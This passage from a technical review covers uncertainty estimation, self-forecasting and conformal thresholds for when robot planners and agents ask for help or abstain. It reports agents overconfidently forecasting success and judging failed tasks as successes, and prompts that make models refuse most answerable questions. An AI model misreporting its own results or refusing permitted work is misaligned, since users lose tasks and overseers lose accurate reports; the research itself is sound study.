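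| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 95 out of 100 |
| Agreement among ten replies | Text | Nine more replies, plus grouping | 10 out of 10 |
| Second pass | Token probabilities, or text for a cruder score | One more call | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled questions | Labelling and training, then almost none | 0.90 |

The five high scores all come from one belief, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Repeating the question shows that the belief is stable, and in the second pass the model judges its answer by the same mistaken rule that produced it. The probe could do better if its training questions included similar misconceptions and the model's activations happened to mark them, but the weak results for predicting correctness give little reason to expect this.

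Phalod's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, suggest that this is a practical problem for the second pass. Qwen-7B's AUROC there was 0.667 with a second pass and 0.742 with multiplied token probabilities. TinyLlama, the smallest model, scored 0.363 with a second pass, which means it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so Phalod doesn't claim that misconceptions alone explain the drop.

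If a test set leaves out the questions that the planner gets wrong in the same way every time, all of these signals will look better than they are.

### What TRAPSBench found inside the models

Pramono and colleagues give evidence that models have an internal signal they fail to act on. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The researchers recorded its activations at 37 layers as it processed their matched items. They then trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable items in one group of scenes and tested it on a different group. For example, a probe trained on videos of balls rolling behind a wall might be tested on videos of tumbling dice.

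Probes have to be tested here on a different group from the one they were trained on. Probes trained and tested on the same group got a perfect score from the first layer onwards, because a video with a wall looks different from one without.

Across the twelve combinations of training and test groups, the AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.913. These are six of them.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC, confabulated items only |
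|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden by a wall | Chaotic scene cut short | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Chaotic scene cut short | Outcome hidden by a wall | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| Unanswerable question, hidden-outcome scenes | Unanswerable question, chaotic scenes | 0.693 | 0.744 |
| Unanswerable question, chaotic scenes | Unanswerable question, hidden-outcome scenes | 0.573 | 0.507 |
| Outcome hidden by a wall | Unanswerable question, chaotic scenes | 0.913 | 0.866 |
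| Unanswerable question, chaotic scenes | Outcome hidden by a wall | 0.860 | 0.876 |

If the model had already abstained on many of the unanswerable items, the probe might just be detecting that it was about to abstain. To check this, Pramono and colleagues repeated the training and testing with only those unanswerable items on which the model had made up an answer, each paired with its answerable partner. The scores, shown in the last column, barely changed. This was expected for the videos, since the model had abstained on fewer than a fifth of them and the restriction removed few items. Still, the result shows that the probe works on the cases that matter, where the model gives no outward sign of doubt.

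The scores are probably too high, because Pramono and colleagues used the test results to choose the best layer for each combination. With 202 test pairs and 37 layers, probes that only guessed could reach about 0.56 this way. The 0.573 is close to that, but the scores above 0.8 are far beyond it. A larger worry is that a probe that has learned an irrelevant visual feature can score well above or well below 0.5 on new videos by chance, and choosing the best layer selects the high scores. The best layer ranged from the 2nd to the 36th, so someone with a new kind of scene wouldn't know which to use. Choosing the layer on a third group of scenes would give a fairer estimate.

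### Missing evidence, or the look of it

The probes might also be responding to visual traces of missing evidence. Neither a clip that ends early nor a clip with a wall shows a ball or a die coming to rest. A probe could detect this absence without the model representing anything like "this can't be answered".

Some of the results fit this reading, since the signal was strongest where the missing information was easiest to notice. A simpler classifier, which compared each item with the average answerable item and the average unanswerable item, caught 89% of the cases where a wall hid the outcome, 34% of those at a tunnel exit and only 7% of those with tumbling dice.

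The unanswerable questions are the best evidence against the idea that the probes only recognise visual cues, such as a wall or a shortened clip. Each question uses the same video as its answerable partner, so a probe trained on these pairs can't have learned those cues. One such probe still separated hidden outcomes from visible ones with an AUROC of 0.860. However, this was again the best result from 37 layers, and it came from the 2nd layer, which is surprisingly early for an abstract judgement about evidence.

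Pramono and colleagues also tested whether changing the signal would change the model's behaviour. They took the average difference between the activations for unanswerable and answerable items at layer 20, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction, v. While the model was answering items from another group, they replaced its activations h with h + αv, for strengths α of up to 10. If v represents something like "evidence is missing", adding it should make the model decline questions it could answer, and subtracting it should make the model answer questions it would have declined.

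When the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, adding the direction raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%, averaged over eight combinations. Without that instruction, adding the direction raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output. This block was weaker in Gemma 4 E4B and absent in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the other two models they tested, so it isn't a general property of vision-language models.

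The effect depended heavily on where the direction came from. The direction from the hidden-outcome videos raised abstention on answerable chaotic scenes from 18% to 90%. The direction from the chaotic scenes worked well on other chaotic scenes, but it raised abstention on answerable hidden-outcome items only from 0% to 2%. So an arbitrary push of the same size doesn't make the model abstain. The effective direction might represent missing evidence or a general habit of hedging, and Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

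There is good evidence that these models contain usable information about unanswerable items and often fail to act on it. The evidence that they know they can't answer is weaker. Control videos in which a wall or an early ending leaves the question answerable would also help test this second claim, because a probe that flags those videos is detecting walls and short clips rather than unanswerable questions.

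Even on the more generous reading, the finding is about evidence missing from a video. For the planner that relies on thick glass, the picture shows the whole jar. No visual evidence is missing, so there is no reason to expect this kind of probe to respond.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A tester can ask an agent how likely it is to complete a whole task, rather than score single answers. The most detailed studies use programming tasks, where automatic tests determine whether the agent succeeded.

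In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, since a model with it might have solved the task before making its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely the model was to solve them.

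In one experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. Each job it accepted paid $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The model had an even chance of being able to do each job, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made roughly nothing. The models' choices were close to rational given their own forecasts of success, so the poor results came mainly from forecasts that were too high. Sonnet's profits rose mostly because it accepted fewer jobs, and it hardly improved at telling which jobs it could do.

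In a third experiment, with 499 longer programming tasks, models updated their forecasts after every step. As they worked, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) later found even larger gaps on harder tasks. They gave three agents 100 tasks that required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

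| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Forecast after reading the code | Forecast after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly. Forecasts made after the models read the code had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, and those made before the work began did slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, but a plausible explanation is that a tidy-looking solution reassures the models even when it's wrong. Forecasts often fell partway through the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

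The last column comes from telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts for successes and failures equally, so rescaling the forecasts would have been better and cheaper. For the other two models, it seemed to lower the forecasts for failures more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, asking a planner how its plan could go wrong might lead it to consider that the jar could crack, if it knows about cracking but didn't think of it.

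Asking several models does not reliably expose a false belief, because the models may share it. Kaddour and colleagues found that before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models had to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Overconfidence seems to carry over from programming to physical work, although a programmer can usually undo a mistake, and a wrong program can look just like a right one, whereas a cracked jar is easy to see. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models generally predicted near-complete success before they began tasks as embodied agents. They lowered their forecasts as they went, and their final judgements were more accurate than their first but generally still too high. In *From Language to Action* (2026),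 which had language models run a simulated robot, every model that failed at least once judged some of its failures to be successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 misjudged all of its failures this way.

Confidence scores can also rank attempts poorly in simulated households. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent not yet trained to forecast failure gave confidence scores that separated its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones with an AUROC of 0.651. Counting the steps taken so far gave 0.750. A tester should therefore compare any confidence signal with a simple baseline such as step count before relying on it. Forecasts for whole tasks also mix physical knowledge with navigation, grasping and planning, so a robot that forecasts its success at chores well may still be wrong about a particular object's physical properties.

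## Setting a threshold for asking for help

A robot with a confidence score still needs a cut-off below which it asks for help. The cost rule sets one, but it works only if the score matches the robot's real chance of success, and planners' scores rarely do. KnowNo, the method of Ren and colleagues, instead uses labelled examples to set the cut-off. It guarantees a chosen success rate even if the scores are poor, as long as certain other assumptions hold. These are reasonable for ambiguous instructions but much less so for missing physical knowledge.

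### From a plan to a multiple-choice question

The planner writes four candidate steps based on the instruction and a written description of the scene. The system adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options, labels them A to E and prompts the planner to choose the correct one. The probability the planner assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.

Scoring single letters also keeps an option's length from affecting its score. In Ren and colleagues' simulated test with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time when whole sentences were scored and 79% of the time when letters were scored.

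The system then keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them. The person supplies the action if the right option is "not listed here", and stops the robot if the system didn't keep the right option.

### Working out the cut-off

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to choose sets of options that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The tester collects tasks of the kind the robot will face, and a person marks the correct option for each. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step tasks. For each task, the tester calculates a score of 1 minus the planner's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means low confidence in that option.

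Suppose 19 tasks give these scores, in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, **0.70**, 0.81, 0.90, 0.97

Now the robot gets a twentieth task, with no correct option marked. If the task comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the order. The chance that it falls in one of the first 16 places, and so is no higher than the 16th score on the list, is 16/20, or 80%. The 16th score is 0.70, so there is an 80% chance that the planner's confidence in the correct option is at least 0.30. The robot doesn't know which option is correct, but if it keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30, it will keep the correct one at least 80% of the time.

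With N labelled tasks and an error allowance of ε, the tester takes the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Here k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If q is that score, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

| New task | Confidence in the five options | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic cup in the sink | 0.88, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 1 | Acts |
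| Heat "the bowl", with two on the counter | 0.46, 0.41, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 | 2 | Asks which one |
| Clear away "that thing" | 0.27, 0.24, 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 | 0 | Stops for help |

A stricter target lowers the cut-off. With an error allowance of 5%, the tester would take the 19th score, 0.97, and the robot would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.03. It would then ask about the plastic cup too, because three options would pass. With an allowance below 5%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the robot would have to keep every option. A tester needs at least 1/ε − 1 labelled tasks for a usable cut-off, which means 99 for an allowance of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

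### What the guarantee promises

This argument holds even if the planner's confidence is inaccurate. A planner with poor confidence scores asks for help more often but still meets the same target. In one comparison, Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

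The 80% is an average over all the sets of 19 tasks that the tester might have collected, and any one set may give a cut-off that is too high or too low. With about 13% of such sets, the robot would keep the correct option less than 70% of the time, and with 1% of them it would do so 56% of the time or less. More labelled tasks reduce this variation. Ren and colleagues used 400 and also lowered the cut-off slightly, so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. For a target of 85%, that means calibrating for an average of about 89%.

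The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks, and collecting more labelled tasks doesn't change that. As with calibration, the failures may all occur in one kind of task, such as those involving the microwave.

Most chores take several steps, and what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before, so the steps aren't independent examples. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it as 1 minus the planner's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. If the planner gives the correct action a confidence of 0.90 for opening the microwave, 0.35 for putting in the plastic bowl and 0.95 for closing the door, the task's score is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. The tester finds the cut-off from these task scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the lowest confidence reaches the cut-off, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the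 whole task. Calibrating each step separately, with an allowance of 5% per step, would guarantee only 75% for a five-step task.

### The original experiments

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions used unusual names for objects, vague positions or vague quantities. With a target of 85% and 200 trials for each kind of instruction, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the five alternatives they tried. It asked for help on 18% of tasks with unusual names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague quantities.

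They then used real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. In another, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
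| Correct plans with no help allowed | 41% | 62% |

A simpler method, which adds options until their total confidence passes a limit, needed help on 81% of the kitchen tasks to get the same share of correct plans as KnowNo. KnowNo asked usefully fewer questions, but its robots still asked for help often.

The kitchen robot chose the right plan often enough but completed only 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. The guarantee assumes that every arm movement succeeds, but only about 86% did.

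Some of the successes were also lucky. In one kitchen task, the user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. There were two sodas and two drawers, but the planner kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's general tendency to choose top drawers.

### Later methods that ask fewer needless questions

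Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) found in *Introspective Planning* that KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions. Their method gives the planner worked examples to reason from. They start with 400 tasks for which people have marked the acceptable options, and a language model explains why those options are acceptable. For a new task, the planner reads the explanations for the three most similar tasks and reasons about its own options. It then either applies a conformal cut-off or directly states which options are acceptable.

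The comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on household tasks with added safety hazards. Both conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, with cut-off | Introspective, stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asks although the task is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overconfident or wrong when it doesn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

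The version without a cut-off did best on nearly every measure, but it has no guarantee. The comparison is a little unfair to the conformal version, which drops options until it is near its 85% target and so would not be expected to reach 96.5%. Still, asking for help less often on clear tasks while making fewer mistakes is a real improvement, and it suggests that better reasoning matters more than the choice of cut-off.

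The explanations can also supply physical facts. If one includes the fact that a plastic tray melts in the oven, a planner that lacked this fact can now use it. This fills a gap that somebody foresaw, but it doesn't show that the planner can detect one that nobody foresaw. The method partly carried over to new material. On 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the version without a cut-off kept the right option 92% of the time, compared with 85% for KnowNo. But Liang and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and warn that this could lead to unsafe behaviour.

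Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the planner so that fewer wrong options pass the cut-off. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for giving the correct action a high probability. They add a penalty for each training example:

penalty = λ × ψ × max(0, r − δ)

Here δ is the current cut-off, r is the planner's confidence in the wrong action it rates highest, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The factor ψ is close to 1 when the planner's confidence in the correct action is well above the cut-off. When that confidence is well below the cut-off, ψ is close to 0, so there is almost no penalty and training focuses on getting the answer right. For example, if the cut-off is 0.30 and the planner gives the correct action 0.50 and a wrong one 0.40, the penalty applies to the 0.10 by which the wrong action exceeds the cut-off. Wang and colleagues recalculate the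 cut-off at regular intervals because the planner's confidence changes during training.

The CoFineLLM experiments used a small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, in a grid world where an agent turns, walks, and moves keys, balls and boxes. With a target of 95%, an ordinary fine-tuned model asked for help on 12.7% of steps and the CoFineLLM model on 9.7%. Both produced correct plans for 98.7% of missions. The relative reduction in help requests was larger with a target of 85% (from 3.7% to 1.0%) and smaller with a target of 96% (from 14.4% to 13.3%). The grid world has no friction, heat or weight, so these results concern navigation and following instructions.

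Another way to ask the user for help less often is to check with a second model first. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that translates instructions into logical formulas for a robot. When several options pass the cut-off, the system keeps only those that a second model also accepts, and asks the user only if more than one is left. This reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The system estimates confidence from repeated answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. In *CovNav* (2026), a navigating robot reasons for longer instead of asking for help, and uses the number of remaining options to decide when to do so.

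### Confident mistakes and the error allowance

Missing physical knowledge can make these methods fail even if the robot's tasks never change. A planner that lacks the knowledge that metal shouldn't be microwaved may give the metal bowl a confidence of 0.95 and the plastic one 0.03. Only the metal bowl is above the 0.30 cut-off, so the robot heats it without asking for help.

This doesn't break the guarantee. The robot would have dropped the correct option on the three tasks that scored above 0.70 in the list of 19, and the 20% allowance permits those failures. Microwave tasks could account for all the failures allowed. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, unsafe instructions, such as a request to put a bowl on the stove, were one of seven equally common types. A planner could fail every unsafe task, 14.3% of the total, and still meet the 85% target if it made almost no other mistakes.

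Confident mistakes affect the cut-off only when they are common. Before fine-tuning, the small model in the study by Wang and colleagues was confidently wrong throughout. Its confidence in the correct actions was so low that the cut-off had to admit all six possible actions, so the agent asked for help at every step. This is sensible for a planner that is nearly always wrong. But if a planner is wrong only about metal, and few tasks in the home involve metal, its mistakes will hardly move the cut-off.

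The guarantee still limits how often such failures can happen across all tasks, but it gives much weaker protection on the tasks the robot does without asking. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo acted alone on 22.5% of tasks. If all the errors allowed by a 15% limit fell on those tasks, the robot would be wrong on 67% of them. The measured error rate on those tasks was 35.3%, more than twice the 15% allowed across all tasks.

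A better score would help, since conformal prediction can't add information that the score lacks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier planner, SayCan, that combines the language model's score for a step with a learned estimate of whether the step will succeed in the current physical state. A tester could calibrate a combined score like this and keep the guarantee, which holds for any score. The combined score would help only with failures that the learned estimate can predict.

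### When no option contains the missing effect

KnowNo lists possible actions without the reasons for or against them. The person who labels the calibration tasks has to know which action is correct. If that person doesn't know that a certain glaze contains metal, they will mark heating the bowl as correct. KnowNo then guarantees that the robot will agree with the labels, including the mistaken ones, at the promised rate.

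If the labeller knows the right action, but it isn't among the planner's four suggestions, the correct label is "an option not listed here". The guarantee covers this option like any other, so on average the robot keeps it often enough. But a planner that fails to detect the problem will give this option very little confidence, and such tasks are among the errors the guarantee allows.

The translation system of Sundarsingh and colleagues has no fifth option, and a correct answer that the models never produce gets a confidence of 0. If enough calibration tasks are like this, the cut-off falls to 0 and the system keeps every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but nobody can choose from such a list. The second model doesn't catch the first model's confident mistakes either, because the system consults it only when the first model leaves several options open.

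*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses predicted physical outcomes as the options. One model predicts what the camera would see after each of several possible movements, another describes the predictions in words, and the planner picks the description that matches the instruction or "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements. Unlike KnowNo, this method distinguishes an unclear instruction from a robot that can't do the task. In tests that included placing a cup in a bin, asking the user questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration.

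However, the guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. For the tests on a real arm, Yuan and colleagues trained the predicting model on 350 recordings of the arm's movements. Recordings like these don't show metal sparking, so the model's predictions would also omit that effect. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) similarly argues that testing a plan in a simulator guarantees nothing until somebody has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes.

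Real outcomes can also replace the labeller's judgement. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking for help by running complete attempts at a task and recording whether each one succeeds. If the attempts use real objects, a cracked jar counts as a failure even if nobody expected it to crack, but the testing will damage some of those objects.

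### A helper who doesn't know either

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always gives the right answer when it is among the options. This assumption is fair when the agent asks which bowl the user wants, but less fair when it asks whether the bowl is microwave-safe.

If the robot asks for help on a share h of its tasks, and the helper answers a share w of its questions wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − wh. The kitchen robot has a target success rate of 85% and asks for help on 67% of its tasks, so a helper who is wrong one time in ten would lower the guarantee to about 78%.

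Liang and colleagues' results on hazards alone show that safety can depend heavily on the person asked for help. Their 200 scenarios included choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave, and instructions that were unsafe whatever the user meant. KnowNo's list contained the right option in 83% of cases, close to its target, but it also contained an unsafe option in 64% of cases. A list with both bowls counts as a success because the method assumes that the person will choose the plastic one, so the guarantee ensures only that the safe option is usually on the list. With introspective planning and no cut-off, only 6% of the lists included an unsafe option. For a user who doesn't know that metal is unsafe in a microwave, that difference matters more than the success rate.

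### Calibrating on physical gaps

Most of the evidence for KnowNo comes from tasks with ambiguous instructions or personal preferences. The method suits these tasks best because the planner's scores often reflect its uncertainty and the user knows the answer. Good results on them are weak evidence that the method works when a task depends on knowledge of materials and forces.

A tester who cares about gaps in physical knowledge could calibrate separately for the tasks that involve them. Suppose the tester collects 19 tasks that all involve the microwave, and the planner is confidently wrong on six of them. With a 20% allowance, the 16th smallest score belongs to one of those six mistakes. If that score is 0.97, the cut-off is 0.03, and the robot will ask about almost every microwave task. Asking that often is reasonable when the planner gets nearly a third of these tasks wrong, and calibrating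 separately leaves the cut-off for drawers and cups unchanged.

The robot could choose the cut-off by a fixed rule, such as whether the instruction involves the microwave, so the planner wouldn't have to recognise the danger itself. But somebody has to realise beforehand that the microwave could be dangerous and collect tasks that involve it, so a hazard nobody has thought of will have no cut-off of its own.

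## Prompts, reasoning and training that change how often agents defer

A developer can make a planner ask for help more often without changing its threshold, by rewording its instructions, letting it reason for longer or training it further. Any of these changes can multiply the number of deferrals, but the extra deferrals may be on tasks the planner could have done.

Suppose a planner defers on 30% of the tasks it can't do and 2% of those it can, and a new prompt raises these rates to 70% and 16%. The planner now defers on more than twice as many of the tasks it can't do, but it may be no better at telling which tasks those are. If it defers whenever its uncertainty about a task exceeds a threshold, a lower threshold would produce both changes.

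Psychologists have a measure for this, from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(deferral rate on tasks it can't do) − z(deferral rate on tasks it can do)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, d′ is 1.5 both before and after, so the prompt only made the planner more cautious. PECS, the TRAPSBench score, doesn't show this. It depends on the gap between the two rates, which grows from 28 to 54 percentage points. (The formula for d′ assumes that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of task, so small differences in it mean little.)

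### Permission to say "I don't know"

Pramono and colleagues tried an explicit hint on TRAPSBench, one extra sentence telling the model not to guess when the evidence is insufficient and to reply "I don't know". With it, the PECS of Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting rose from 0.197 to 0.568, while its accuracy went from 72% to 71%.

Wu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on AbstainEQA. A general prompt about abstaining raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's recall from 28.6% to 75.9% but lowered its precision from 76.9% to 56.8%. Half of the questions have answers, so these figures imply that the model declined to answer about 9% of the answerable questions without the prompt and about 58% with it.

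The table gives the rates without and with permission to abstain. The d′ values are rough, since they come from published averages.

| Model | Test | Defers when it should | Defers when it should answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | TRAPSBench | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 1.6 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | TRAPSBench | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | TRAPSBench | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 1.7 → 1.4 |
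| Qwen3-VL 8B | TRAPSBench | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | AbstainEQA | 28.6% → 75.9% | 8.6% → 57.6% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | RoboAbstention | 18.2% → 93.6% | Not measured | Unknown |

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because the AbstainEQA result comes from a small model, and on TRAPSBench the prompt mostly made small models cautious while helping large ones discriminate. Gemma's PECS rose from 0.160 to 0.215 even though its d′ fell, so a tester who looked only at PECS would have concluded that its judgment had improved.

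Model size is probably not the whole explanation. The answerable TRAPSBench videos show the full outcome, so a capable model has little reason to doubt its answer. The answerable AbstainEQA questions are about details of a home in a long video. The 7B model's score for correct answers on these was initially only 63%, so some of its new refusals may have been sensible. The extra sentence in the TRAPSBench prompt also describes exactly the kind of gap that benchmark contains, whereas AbstainEQA includes questions of taste and ambiguous references. Running one model with one prompt on both benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

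More detailed instructions don't reliably help. On AbstainEQA, a more detailed prompt gave the 7B model a recall of 61.9% and a precision of 60.1%, so its d′ was about the same as with the general prompt. For an agent that explores a building before answering, the same kind of prompt raised recall from 27.2% to 99.5%. But its precision was 49.9%, and half of the test questions have answers, so the agent was declining to answer almost every question.

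Yeke and colleagues raised a planner's abstention rate on 1,000 RoboAbstention instructions from 18.2% to 93.6% by adding a written policy on abstaining and worked examples, with at least one example for each reason to abstain. The policy alone gave 90.8% and the examples alone gave 90.5%. RoboAbstention has no instructions that the robot should carry out, so these results don't show whether the planner got better at judging when to abstain. The starting rate was low partly because the original prompt discouraged the model from stopping to ask, telling it to say what it would do to complete the task and to be "concise and action-oriented".

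Changing the output format can affect how often a model abstains. When Pramono and colleagues asked for a reason and a final answer as structured data, without mentioning abstention, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B abstained on 15% of the unanswerable items instead of 35%. A large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 5.4% of the answerable items, up from 1.4%. A developer who changes a planner's output format should therefore measure again how often it defers.

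### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering can help a model detect that information is missing, but it can also produce a justification for answering anyway. The evidence is mixed on which effect is larger.

| Model | Change | Share of warranted abstentions made |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (TRAPSBench) | Reasoning off → on | 34% → 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (TRAPSBench) | Low → default reasoning | 30% → 30% |
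| GPT-5 (TRAPSBench) | No → medium → high reasoning | 12% → 9% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B (TRAPSBench) | Ordinary → reasoning version | 38% → 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B (AbstainEQA) | Ordinary → reasoning version | 23.6% → 25.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (AbstainEQA) | Ordinary → reasoning version | 31.3% → 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AbstainEQA) | Without → with reasoning | 44.1% → 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (RoboAbstention) | No → low → medium → high reasoning | 14.2% → 14.8% → 11.6% → 9.8% |

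The largest study of the question, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), uses only text. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including maths and science problems with the necessary facts removed. The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in maths and science, which their training emphasised.

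Kirichenko and colleagues then varied the reasoning budget of s1.1, one of the reasoning models, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made its answers more accurate, but its abstention didn't change on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. All of these models are now old.

Most of the proposed causes concern training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. They suggest that such rewards favour a definite answer even when the question has none. Pramono and colleagues similarly suspect rewards for fluent, committed reasoning that don't penalise speculation. They think that differences in training could explain why Gemini and Qwen moved in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues say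 that longer reasoning made explanations wordier but didn't make abstention better calibrated.

Yeke and colleagues instead suggest that a planner with more time finds more workarounds. Their results by instruction type give this some support. When reasoning was raised from none to high, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6% when an object was absent and from 17.7% to 5.1% when the instruction was vague. The rate hardly changed for contradictory instructions or for those that needed a sense or skill the robot lacked. The model declined none of the 50 physically impossible instructions without reasoning and four with high reasoning, which is too few to show a trend. As with the plans to squeeze an object, some of these workarounds may be reasonable.

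In some of these cases, reasoning seems to change a model's willingness to abstain more than its ability to tell when it should. The precision figures for Qwen3-VL 32B on AbstainEQA imply that the reasoning version also declined fewer answerable questions, 2.0% instead of 4.5%, and d′ was about 1.2 or 1.3 for both versions. On TRAPSBench, permission to say "I don't know" removed the difference between the two large Qwen models, with PECS values of 0.446 with reasoning and 0.441 without. One added sentence in the prompt would be unlikely to do this if the reasoning version had lost the ability to recognise gaps.

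The models' written reasoning fits this account. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 made-up answers from each of several models and found that the reasoning models expressed doubt in 17% to 24% of theirs. The large Qwen reasoning model expressed doubt most often but was the least likely to abstain when it did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Counting that doubt as abstention is a poor fix because it lowers precision, especially for a model like s1.1 that was trained to question itself.

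Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, labelled each sentence of models' reasoning and found that the models needed at most about the first quarter of it to identify what information a question lacked. They then trained four small models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, and a penalty for continuing to reason after settling whether the question had enough information. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept most of their ability to answer. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so part of the improvement might not carry over to other questions.

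### Fine-tuning that learned the wording

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. This raised the share of questions on which it made the right choice from 59.6% to 86.5%. Its recall rose from 26.9% to 83.3% and its precision from 77.7% to 89.1%. These figures imply that d′ rose from 0.8 to 2.2, a large improvement in discrimination by the standard used for the prompts.

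But the model had learned to discriminate between phrasings. Wu and colleagues tried several versions that couldn't use the right video.

| Version | Right choice to answer or abstain |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% |
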